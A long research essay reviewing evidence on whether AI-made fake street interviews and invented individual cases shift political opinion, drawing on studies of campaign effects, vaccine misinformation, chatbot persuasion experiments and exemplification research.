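Budak and colleagues think the greatest risk from misinformation lies with the small groups who consume the most of it, and they expect exposure to be higher outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms moderate less and researchers have little data. Simon, Altay and Mercier give the same warning about their own argument. The fake vox pop about the Duterte impeachment, which drew far more views than the British and Australian ones, came from the Philippines. Researchers also disagree about whether the threat is small in rich countries. Scientific American describes a vigorous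 dispute and mentions a commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

The sceptics' best evidence on AI content comes from 2024. Simon and Altay collect counts from several countries. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

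Counts like these go out of date quickly. In 2026 a single Australian page had dozens of fake interviews, more than the Turing Institute found in a whole British campaign (though the Institute counted only viral ones). Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024, but warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to look up election information and to create it. The argument from attention doesn't depend on the counts, and it has held up better.

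### What real campaigns achieve

If professional campaigns with large budgets can barely change people's minds, a page run from Sri Lanka seems unlikely to do better. The main evidence on campaigns is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which pooled existing field experiments in which American campaigns sent mail, telephoned, knocked on doors or ran advertisements, and added nine large studies of doorstep canvassing. The effects below are changes in vote share, in percentage points, from the pooled experiments. The interval is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

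| Type of election and timing | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured soon after | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

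An effect of 0.13 percentage points means that contact persuades about one voter in 800. The nine canvassing studies found an average effect of zero, even though voters can't have missed the message when someone talked to them about it on their doorstep.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to two conditions. Close to a general election, voters have already heard whatever they are willing to take in. They also know each candidate's party, and most decide their vote on that basis. In a ballot measure, people vote directly on a policy, and the ballot lists no party next to the options.

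The last row of the table is the closest to policy opinion, and it shows an average effect of about three points, enough to decide a close referendum. The zero that sceptics often quote is the right figure for candidates. However, 12 of the 23 estimates behind the three-point average come from one study of mailings, and many of the ballot measures were about things like redistricting or teachers' pay, on which a lot of voters had probably never formed a view. American voters' views on issues, including immigration and welfare, now line up closely with their party. The effect of a story about an invented migrant would therefore probably fall somewhere between the results for candidates and for ballot measures, and for strong partisans I expect it to be much closer to zero.

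Showing people many weak messages doesn't seem to persuade them much. Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The advertisements produced small differences in turnout and little else. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on how people rated the candidates or whether they voted. Both experiments were about elections, and neither tested advertisements built around individual cases.

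### Known sources and opponents' answers

Most people get their political news from a handful of outlets, and Simon and Altay argue that this protects them. A shaky phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one from an unknown account, because viewers trust the BBC to check its footage. AI can improve a video's quality but can hardly make its source more trustworthy, and an outlet that used AI to mislead people would risk losing its audience.

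That protection fails when a trusted outlet passes on a fake, as Fox News Digital and ZDF both did. Budak and colleagues themselves describe mainstream media as a key route for false claims to reach broad audiences, so one newsroom mistake may matter more than all the views a clip gets on its own page.

Kalla and Broockman cite earlier research in which hearing both sides of a debate reduced, and often eliminated, the influence of each side's framing. They attribute their own estimate of zero effect to voters having already heard both sides before the message reached them. The estimate is not evidence that opposing campaigns cancelled each other out, because the experiments assigned voters to contact at random and an opposing campaign had no way to answer only the people who had received the message.

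Correcting a fake can reduce its influence. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning. A correction afterwards reduced that influence, but only a correction combined with an earlier warning about AI removed it entirely. Fact-checkers also have to reach the people who saw the fake, which will be hard if attention is as scarce as the sceptics say.

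### One doctor's death

The most important reply to the sceptics is a study that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They examined how much Facebook content reduced Americans' willingness to take a Covid vaccine, and defined a story's impact as its effect on each person who sees it, multiplied by the number of views. They estimated both quantities, whereas sceptics tend to emphasise the views and laboratory researchers the effect.

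VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments behind the first half of the calculation. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered questions about their vaccination intentions before and after. A single false item lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The other experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared vaccine articles, which separate raters had scored for qualities such as how surprising, plausible or familiar they were. The only quality that consistently predicted the effect was how strongly the headline implied that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. Once the researchers took this into account, it no longer mattered whether the headline was false.

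The researchers then predicted the effect of each of 13,206 links about the vaccine that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined this with the link's exposure to estimate impact across the platform (MIT Sloan, 2024). Links that fact-checkers had flagged got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. That is one view for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million American users. If each view causes a loss of 1.5 pp, the average loss across all users is about 0.06 pp, close to the 0.05 pp that the researchers reported.

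Stories that cast doubt on the vaccine but weren't flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per user, and Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts their effect at 46 times that of flagged stories. Each view of an unflagged story did less damage than a view of a flagged one, but unflagged stories had far more views. The biggest single link was a *Chicago Tribune* report, which CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary of the research, quotes as beginning "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had about 55 million views, so a loss of 0.24 percentage points per view would match the harm from all the flagged stories combined.

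The doctor is an exemplar, and the headline about him gave no base rate. In *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?*, Your Local Epidemiologist quotes the researchers on similar headlines, which reported the deaths of young, healthy people without mentioning how rare such deaths were.

The estimate has weaknesses. Participants were shown the headlines by a researcher rather than coming across them on their own, and they reported whether they intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. The calculation also adds up effects over many views, which may overstate the total if a fifth alarming headline has less effect than the first. The experiments compared headlines by how harmful they made the vaccine look, so they can't show that a story about one doctor has more effect than an equally alarming statistic. The outcome was also a personal medical decision, and someone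 who puts off a vaccination hasn't necessarily changed their mind about vaccination policy.

Even so, the result fits poorly with the broad sceptical claim that media content hardly moves anyone. It also undermines a calculation by Simon, Altay and Mercier. They argue that, because people see far more reliable than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance towards misinformation. They count everything from a reliable source as counteracting misinformation, but the most damaging story in the Facebook data came from an established newspaper.

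The result on the narrower question of invented cases mostly favours the sceptics. The false stories reached few people, partly because Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer users, while a true story reached a fifth of Facebook's American audience. A headline's source made no significant difference to its effect on those who saw it, which counts against the idea that people discount unknown sources. An established newspaper could still reach far more people with a story, however. The data covered links but not videos uploaded straight to Facebook, which is the form most fake vox pops take.

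The doctor's death also narrows one of the exceptions to the supply argument. Deaths like his were extremely rare, so by the earlier arithmetic real cases should have been scarce. But a campaigner against the vaccine needed only one case, not 20,000, once that case had drawn 55 million views. Invented cases have a clear advantage only where no real case exists or nobody has been able to report one.

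## The case that AI persuades with facts more than with stories

The third view is that AI persuades mainly with facts and arguments, and that a moving story about one person adds little. If so, mass-produced stories about invented welfare claimants would persuade people less than mass-produced facts and arguments.

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. Unlike the carjacking and farm experiments, they measured support for policies.

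### Eight ways to persuade

The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each rated a policy by answering three questions on a 0 to 100 scale, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and then answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group also chatted with a model, but about a non-political topic such as cats or working from home.

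A model trying to persuade a participant received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The plain prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to lead with evidence the participant was unlikely to know, cite studies and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. The storytelling prompt told it to open with a short story about a sympathetic person, add specific emotional details and invite the participant to share a story in return. Other prompts told it to listen first, appeal to the participant's moral values, describe what other people think or argue like a professional debater. The last prompt described all these methods and let the model choose.

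### What a story added

The storytelling prompt was about as persuasive as the plain prompt. The pooled difference is −0.02 pp, with a standard error of 0.23, so the true difference probably lies between about −0.5 and +0.4 pp. The information prompt was 2.29 pp more persuasive than the plain one, and this estimate is just as precise. The table gives the results for each round of conversations (the first experiment had two) and the average number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation.

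| Round | Storytelling vs plain (pp) | Information vs plain (pp) | Claims, plain | Claims, storytelling | Claims, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first conversation | −0.64 | +1.41 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | +0.75 | +2.65 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Experiment 2 | +0.32 | +2.05 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Experiment 3 | −0.80 | +2.81 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 21.8 |

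None of the four storytelling results differs significantly from zero by the usual standard. They vary slightly more than chance alone would usually produce, so stories may help with some models or issues and hurt with others.

The storytelling chatbots did persuade people, but no more than chatbots that weren't told which method to use. The plain prompt moved people by 8.34 pp compared with the control group, and the difference between the two prompts was about zero, so the storytelling prompt also moved them by about 8.3 pp. That is a big effect for a nine-minute conversation, and part of the effect of such conversations was still there a month later.

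This could be because the stories persuaded people about as well as the arguments they replaced, or because the stories did nothing and the rest of the conversation produced the whole effect. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because nobody received a story on its own. The storytelling prompt also told models to include relevant facts in their stories.

The prompt about other people's opinions is relevant to fake vox pops because its instructions were to give examples of how people in the participant's community might see the issue, with statistics on local support where possible. It was no more persuasive than the plain prompt (+0.04 pp). Hearing from a chatbot that the neighbours agree is different from watching them say so in the street, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to change policy attitudes by faking public feeling. Appealing to moral values was 0.78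 pp less persuasive than the plain prompt, and listening first was 1.53 pp less.

Tailoring didn't help much either. Models that had personal information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, were 0.43 percentage points more persuasive. This fits the earlier results for targeted messages from GPT-4.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, 466,769 in all, and had two professional fact-checkers count those in a sample of 198 messages. The fact-checkers' average count had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. People's own ratings of how much they had learned showed the same pattern.

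This rule fits some prompts better than others. In the third experiment, storytelling conversations had 2.6 more claims than plain ones, which should have made them about 0.8 pp more persuasive, but they were 0.8 pp less persuasive. The prompt about other people's opinions is a clearer exception. It produced 7.6 more claims than the plain prompt in that experiment, which should have added 2.3 pp, but it was 0.9 pp less persuasive. The content of the claims must therefore matter as well as their number, and other people's support for a policy seems to be a weak reason to support it.

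The researchers varied the prompts, not the number of claims alone, and the information prompt also told models to correct misconceptions and explain complicated things simply. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The experiments provide strong evidence that the information prompt worked, but weaker evidence that it worked because of the number of claims.

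### Facts that are not true

Many of the persuasive claims were inaccurate. Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share was 62% under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For Grok-3, it fell from 73% to 45%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 percentage points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

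To test whether the falsehoods themselves were persuasive, the researchers prompted one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive with this prompt than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that invention doesn't help persuade, because the instruction to fabricate increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Information prompts in that experiment produced about nine claims per conversation, so the increase amounts to one extra false claim every four or five conversations. Models that already get many facts wrong don't change much when told to make facts up. The result is also of little use for judging a message whose central claim is invented, as it is in a synthetic exemplar.

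### Champion debaters and a slower AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with people. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

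The debaters moved people by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its messages averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54, and it wrote them almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They also made a slower version of the AI that matched the debaters' usual speed and message length. The normal AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points, but the slower version tied with them.

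Slowing the AI down cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

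This supports the third view, but shorter messages leave less room for everything, including stories. In the policy experiments, every AI also had the information prompt, so no experiment tested a storytelling AI. The nearest evidence on stories comes from the human persuaders, who said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, the researchers grouped these three approaches, so the result could hide an effect of stories if the other two worked less well. The persuaders also chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

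The most surprising result is about charity, where appeals often feature a single child's story. An AI prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Again, the study did not test an AI that told stories.

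The two sets of experiments gave different results on false claims. In the third of the earlier experiments, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell them apart, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether people felt their partner had lied. The results from the debater experiments give less reason to hope that people will see through invented cases, although both sets of results are correlations.

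### When asking for facts backfires

The advantage of the information prompt did not hold up across newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's side, so their percentages are not comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale.

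In the first experiment, talking to a chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. But the information prompt, which the researchers had copied from the earlier British experiments, gave no overall advantage. It raised support by 19.6 points on tuition, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt, and by 13.9 points on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3.

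The averages hide differences between models. In the second experiment, asking for information cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. It increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, though both gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for GPT-5 is odd because earlier GPT models had gained a lot from the same kind of prompt. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts, so the prompt could mostly make them duller, but the experiments didn't test that explanation.

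Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change. Urging people to take action, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with more attitude change, and rebutting their views was associated with less. The causation could easily run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only to someone it has already persuaded and argue most with someone it hasn't.

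An AI identified the ten strategies by comparing the conversations, and storytelling was not among them. The experiments had no storytelling prompt either. They therefore weaken the claim that AI persuades best with facts, but they give no reason to think that stories work better.

### From chatbots to invented people

A chatbot is at a disadvantage when telling stories because it has no personal experiences to draw on. In the British experiments, the consent form warned people that they might talk to an AI, and the storytelling prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online instead of itself. Participants therefore got second-hand stories, and many must have known that a machine was telling them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that stories may work less well when AI tells them, whereas human canvassers have changed attitudes by exchanging personal stories with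 voters.

A synthetic exemplar hides this handicap, because viewers see the invented woman in Atlanta describe her own life and have no reason to think about who wrote the script. But the human persuaders who competed with AI had real experiences to draw on, and their less factual conversations did no better than their factual ones. The handicap probably explains some of the weak result for storytelling, though it's hard to say how much.

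A video in a feed also gives people much less time than a conversation does. The British researchers tested static 200-word messages, which moved people by 6.1 percentage points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with these models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively. But the researchers varied the persuasive strategy only in conversations, so the static messages can't be used to compare storytelling with information.

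At a normal speaking pace, a 20-second clip contains about 50 words. That is roughly the length of one message from the slowed-down AI, which contained about two claims. At 0.30 pp per claim, two claims would add 0.6 pp. Facts had an advantage in these experiments because there were a lot of them, and a short clip doesn't have room for that many. This removes the main reason to expect facts to persuade more than a story in that format, though it isn't evidence that 50 words of story would do better.

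Facts and stories also overlap more than the names of the prompts suggest. A viewer who believes the Atlanta woman's account learns how much a claimant can receive in food stamps, that people buy them, and what they pay. The headline about the doctor who died after a Covid vaccine was also both a story about one man and a factual claim. If AI persuades by telling people relevant things they didn't know, a believable exemplar can do the same.

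If the third view is right, an invented claimant who seems to reveal how people cheat the system should change more minds than an invented passer-by who is fed up with immigration, because the passer-by tells viewers almost nothing new. A test would give people the same information at the same length, either as one person's experience or as a general statement. Neither the British experiments nor the American benchmark did this.

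Even a fair test on policy attitudes could miss some of the effects of exemplars. The chatbot experiments measured only whether people supported a policy, so a story that convinced someone that benefit fraud is widespread without changing their view of benefits would have counted as having no effect.

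## Do individual cases change what people want or only what they think is common?

Individual cases do both, but in experiments with human-made exemplars they change people's sense of how common something is more than their policy attitudes. This matters because someone who pays for made-up stories about benefit cheats presumably wants tougher benefit rules, not just a public that thinks fraud is more common.

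### What the pooled experiments show

Across 26 tests with 5,480 people, messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages with base rates or no exemplars. The average effect was 0.26, between small and medium by the usual conventions. The pooled evidence looks weaker when researchers separate people's beliefs about the world from their own opinions. Exemplars then most clearly affect estimates of how common something is and what the public thinks, and the effects are less robust when the analysis accounts for many of the measurements coming from the same people.

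Suppose an experiment asks each participant four questions about benefit fraud, and any two answers have a correlation of 0.6. Together, the four answers contain only as much information as about 1.4 unrelated answers (4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6)). Without that correction, researchers who count them as four separate results will think their average is much more precise than it is.

The two sets of results are compatible because they address different questions. The figure of 0.26 measures only persuasion, so it can't show whether perceptions would have changed more. It also comes from comparing messages that contain a case with messages that don't, whereas many experiments on perceptions, including the farm experiment, show everyone some cases and vary the mix. Neither set of results is specifically about support for government policies.

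Research on vividness has the same limitation. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments that compared duller messages with vivid ones, which used features such as photographs, concrete language or personal testimony. The vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 SD more than the duller ones, and intentions to act by 0.39 SD more. Without outliers, these averages fall to 0.17 and 0.22 SD.

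About four fifths of the samples were students, and only three of the experiments dealt with anything other than health or commercial products. In the largest of those three, with 171 students, the vivid message was 0.46 SD less persuasive than the dull one. One explanation for such results is that striking details distract people from the argument. Vividness helped less with unpleasant topics, such as disease, than with pleasant ones, such as a product for sale. If that pattern extends to politics, vividness would help less in clips about fraud and crime than in clips about pleasant topics.

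Blondé and Girandola also describe earlier experiments in which vivid details made people rate a message as more persuasive without changing their attitudes any further. Someone who worries about how a fake food stamp confession will affect other viewers may likewise be overestimating its effect.

### Passers-by on Belgian television

Two Belgian experiments come closest to testing fake vox pops. In both, the researchers used interviews they had made up, and the policy question was whether the government should spend money on bike paths or highways.

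Lefevere and colleagues put an invented news item into a real broadcast by the country's main television channel. They used the voice of one of the channel's regular journalists and a microphone identical to the channel's. The item said that a town had decided to improve its motorway exits, which would delay its bike paths. The 1,670 participants saw either three passers-by, one university expert or one local politician, who supported or opposed the decision. They then rated their own preference on a five-point scale.

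People who saw passers-by in favour of bike paths were 0.43 points more supportive of them than people who saw passers-by in favour of roads. That is about 11 pp on a 0 to 100 scale, or roughly 0.3 SD. The gap was 0.27 points when people saw experts instead, and slightly negative when they saw politicians, though the gap for politicians was no larger than chance could explain. The researchers had also asked about transport a month earlier, and adjusting for those answers widened the gaps to 0.48 points for passers-by and 0.36 for experts.

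These numbers overstate the effect of one clip because they measure the gap between two clips that pushed viewers in opposite directions. If both clips were equally persuasive, each moved viewers by about half the gap. The experiment can't confirm this because every group saw an interview. It also compared three passers-by with one expert, so some of the passers-by's advantage may come from their number.

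In *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters*, Beckers (2019) also measured perceived public opinion. Each of the 2,175 participants watched one of 12 news clips, about a minute long, in which four passers-by all took the same side. Participants then gave their own preference and guessed what most Flemish people would prefer, both on seven-point scales. In some clips the passers-by said what the government should do. In others they only described an experience, such as falling off a bike because of a hole in the path. The table shows how much the answers of people who watched pro-bike clips differed from those of people who watched pro-road clips.

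| What the passers-by did | Gap in perceived public opinion (points) | Gap in own opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an opinion | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Described an experience | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Both kinds together | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Overall, a minute of televised interviews shifted people's stated opinions by 0.28 SD and their perception of public opinion by about twice as much, roughly 0.65 SD. The shift in stated opinions is close to the result for passers-by in the earlier Belgian experiment.

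The advantage of plain opinions is some evidence against the idea that exemplars persuade by giving people new information, but the stories in this experiment contained little that people didn't already know. Most people know that bike paths have holes in them, whereas few know the street price of food stamps.

Some of the clips introduced the interviews as a non-representative survey of a few random people. In a pre-test, about three quarters of viewers noticed this kind of warning, but it did not reduce the interviews' influence. This matches the old experiment in which people overreacted to a welfare recipient even when they had heard she was atypical.

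Both experiments show that scripted passers-by can change stated preferences when viewers believe the interviews are real. However, participants saw the interviews in a familiar news programme. A Facebook page run from Sri Lanka can imitate the street interviews but can't reproduce that setting. Few people also have fixed views on bike paths, unlike on immigration or welfare, and both experiments asked for opinions straight after the clip.

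### Stories about one person

*Ripping Yarn* (Gooch, 2017) found a smaller effect on a more partisan subject. Some American voters read that Joe Biden, then vice president, had met Barbara Johnson, a 70-year-old who had worked in a children's hospital for almost 40 years. She couldn't afford medication and nursing care on her Social Security benefits. On a 0 to 100 scale, support for making high earners pay more into Social Security averaged 72 among people who read her story and 68 among those who got only the question. Support rose by 3 or 4 points among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, but only the rise among Democrats was statistically significant.

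In a separate experiment, Gooch replaced Barbara Johnson with "seniors" in general and left the rest of the story almost unchanged. Support rose by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Gooch concludes that a named individual is more persuasive than a group, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between 4 points for Johnson and 2 for the seniors is small for experiments with 258 to 416 people per group. Democrats responded more to the seniors (8 points) than to Johnson (4 points), while support among Republicans fell by 6 points when they read about the seniors.

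Johnson's story raised Biden's favourability by about 6 points, more than it raised support for the policy. Politicians therefore have a good reason to tell such stories even if the stories barely affect support for the policy. An anonymous page that posts a story about an invented pensioner doesn't get this benefit.

*Ripping Yarn* also describes a real person from the 2008 presidential campaign whose story was not quite true. The man, who became known as Joe the Plumber, told Barack Obama that he was about to buy a business making $250,000 or more a year, and that Obama's plan would raise his taxes. He actually earned about $40,000 and would have gained from the plan. The candidates mentioned him 26 times in one debate over tax. Within days, voters' liking for John McCain was more closely tied to the belief that only Obama would raise their taxes. This is suggestive at best, because the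 debate included many other arguments about tax.

Abortion is a harder test because most people have firm views on it. *The Personal is Political* (2025) let some participants choose what to read and gave others a message at random. Personal accounts of abortion reached a broader audience than the other appeals tested and were more persuasive. The audience result matters for the sceptics' argument about attention because, if people would rather read a story than an argument, stories can change more minds in total even when both are equally persuasive to those who read them.

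Stories told in conversation have also changed attitudes. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. They conclude that exchanging stories without judging the other person can durably reduce exclusionary attitudes, which include prejudice and opposition to policies that would help these groups. By contrast, the same researchers found an average effect of zero when canvassers campaigned for candidates.

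A video can supply only the storytelling half of such an exchange, since it can't listen to the viewer's own story, but that may be the more useful half. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separately tested several techniques that earlier conversations had combined. Its results support "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. A video of an invented migrant describing her journey offers something similar, though without a canvasser to hold the viewer's attention.

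### Does any kind of message reliably do better?

If personal testimony dependably persuaded voters, campaigns should have noticed by now. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. They had every experiment in the archive they used, so their results aren't skewed by researchers publishing only their successes.

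Advertisements with positive testimonials were not clearly more or less persuasive than others. Persuasiveness did vary a lot, and advertisements were commonly 50% more or 50% less persuasive than average. But theories about what makes an advertisement effective explained little of this variation, and a feature that helped in one election often made no difference in another. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, similarly reports small effects across 59 experiments, whatever the message, sender or audience.

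The pattern extends well beyond politics. Researchers have compared pairs of messages that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell a story, use humour or show a picture. Across 30 such choices and 1,149 studies, the typical advantage of the better option is about 0.2 standard deviations. For 28 of the 30, including whether to tell a story, the results vary so much that the next study could plausibly favour the other option.

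These results are evidence against a general rule that cases persuade better than other messages. A particular case could still be very persuasive, but a campaigner would probably have to test many cases to find it.

### The identifiable victim

The best-known argument for the power of a single case comes from charitable giving. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a great many people would mail in money to save a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but hardly anyone would donate if lower taxes made hospitals worse and caused a few more deaths. Psychologists later named this the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims.

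Recent attempts to repeat two of the main experiments have failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. When Maier and colleagues repeated and extended it in 2024, the effect explained 0.0% of the variation in their results, with an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 SD between two equally sized groups.

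In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, people were no more willing to contribute when a single victim was identified than when one was not.

Gooch counters with the photograph of a young boy found dead on a Turkish beach during the Syrian refugee crisis. People saw the image about 20 million times on social media, and in the week after it appeared, a Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees averaged more than 100 times as many daily donations as in the week before. No experiment with written appeals has produced an effect close to that size. But the photograph also led the news around the world, reminded people that there was an emergency and gave them something to talk about. The replications tested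 appeals to which researchers had added identifying details, and most synthetic exemplars are more like those appeals than like a photograph that leads the news worldwide.

Donations are also a poor guide to policy attitudes. Someone can give £20 to refugees and still want fewer of them to settle in their country.

### Whose views change

In two experiments, researchers measured how well participants knew and could apply the principles of statistical inference, then showed them messages about risks. Vivid exemplars had less influence on the risk perceptions of participants with higher scores. This supports the idea that exemplars work partly because people treat a biased sample as a fair one. But the researchers didn't randomly assign statistical skill, so other differences between participants could explain the result. The outcome was also perceived risk rather than support for a policy,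 and a person who corrects for a biased sample may still be moved by the suffering of the individual in it.

How people use exemplars to judge public opinion also depends on how similar the exemplars are to the group being judged. In *The role of similarity in exemplification effects*, Peter and Zerback (2017) asked 146 students to read about a plan to charge higher entrance fees at a popular recreation area. Four citizens, all young or all elderly, commented on the plan, and three of the four took the same side. When students estimated what young people thought, they followed the young citizens and ignored the elderly ones. They relied more on the elderly citizens when estimating what elderly people thought. When they estimated the opinion of all citizens, they followed whichever group they had seen.

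The students therefore sensibly considered which group a speaker belonged to, but they still treated four people as a guide to a whole city. This suggests that speakers in fake vox pops need to look like members of the public whose opinion they are supposed to represent, and that viewers won't require much more.

Students' own opinions followed a less consistent pattern. When most of the citizens supported the plan, students who read comments from young people were half a standard deviation more favourable to it than students who read comments from elderly people. When most of the citizens opposed the plan, the speakers' age made no difference. The experiment didn't measure what students thought beforehand, so it can't show whether young supporters won students over or elderly supporters put them off.

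The evidence is mixed on whether exemplars only work on people who already agree. In the Belgian experiment with passers-by, experts and politicians, the effect did not differ significantly between people who had favoured bikes, people who had favoured roads and people with no clear preference, but their earlier views predicted their final opinions far better than the clip did. In the story about Barbara Johnson, the change was clearest among members of Biden's party, as one would expect when a politician tells the story.

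Other differences are less well established. *Exemplification effects*, by Spence, Lachlan and colleagues, reanalyses three studies of terrorism, food ingredients and bed bugs, and suggests that exemplars affect men and women differently. *Do third-person perceptions amplify exemplification effects?* describes an experiment in which 112 people saw one user's comment about a university course. Beliefs about how strongly the media influence other people could amplify the comment's effect. If this holds for politics, a viewer who thinks everyone else falls for fake vox pops might conclude that public opinion is shifting, even if their own opinion doesn't change.

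### From a changed belief to a changed preference

An exemplar that at first changes only what people think is common could still change which policies they support later. Someone who comes to believe that most people want lower immigration might gradually adopt that view, and someone who comes to believe that fraud is rampant might start to favour benefit cuts.

The Belgian vox pops shifted perceived public opinion by 0.65 SD and people's own opinions by 0.28 SD. If the change in perceived opinion caused all of the change in people's own opinions, a shift of one SD in perceived opinion would have to move their own opinions by about 0.43 SD. In the recreation area experiment, students' own opinions correlated at 0.46 with their estimates of what all citizens thought, which looks like a close match.

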